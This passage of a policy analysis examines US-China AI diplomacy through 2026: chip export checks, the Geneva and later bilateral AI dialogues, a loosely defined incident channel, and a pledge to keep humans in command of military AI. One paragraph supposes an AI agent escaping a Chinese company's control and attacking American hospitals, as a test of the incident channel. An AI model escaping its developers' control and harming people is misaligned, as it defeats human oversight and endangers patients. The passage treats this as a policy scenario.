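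That is one episode, and China may have had commercial motives. Nobody appears to have measured whether export enforcement makes foreign owners less willing to accept the same tools under an agreement. Avellar and Grunewald could also reply that smugglers' attempts to defeat the checks would expose weaknesses while the stakes were fairly low. Enforcement could well make the tools more reliable while also making foreign owners trust them less.

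The United States could reduce the distrust while keeping its controls. It could publish the location software for outsiders to examine, give foreign owners a copy of their own results, and run the same checks at a few American data centres that volunteered. In the 1960s, it similarly offered a handful of its own reactors for international inspection. These measures would not require the United States to admit Chinese officials, and they would make a later offer of mutual checks more believable.

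### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. The most significant result came that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that official talks then lapsed for more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues that practical cooperation should go on alongside competition.

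Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Its first session took place that September, during the eighth round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade talks have some advantages as a setting for discussing chips, because the same ministry issues China's export licences and approves American end-use visits. They also make it easier for negotiators to overlook AI safety while discussing tariffs and farm goods.

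The two governments announced the main result after Xi's state visit to Washington later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the announcement, which are nearly identical. The dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and a separate channel will let the governments communicate about AI incidents. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese version put it in November.

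Neither version defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear what would be serious enough to warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

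If an AI agent escaped a Chinese company's control and attacked American hospitals, Beijing could use the channel to explain that the attack was an accident, which might prevent a dangerous overreaction. But the published terms would not entitle American officials to see the company's logs or inspect the computers involved, so they would have to decide whether to believe the message. The channel would be more useful if the receiving government had the right to ask for specific records. That right might be easier to negotiate than inspections because it would apply only after an incident.

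The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports what Bessent said he expected from the dialogue on 10 November. He wanted the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command. He did not propose checks on chips. Testing is the closest the agenda comes to verification, but if each country tests only its own models and describes its methods, neither can confirm the other's results.

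Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent announced the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The pledge would be very hard to verify, because an outsider watching a missile launch can't tell whether a person or a program gave the order.

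Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. They may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange, held one privately, or missed the date.

The terms published in September include no inspections, chip counts, location checks or exchange of data on computing power. Both governments do use the word "reciprocity". Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun placed the dialogue within a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), and Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity" in his November speech. Both men were describing the relationship as a whole, not checks on computing power.

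Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could add chips to the agenda, but they also have to settle a tariff deal and decide what happens to the trade truce, which expires on 10 January.
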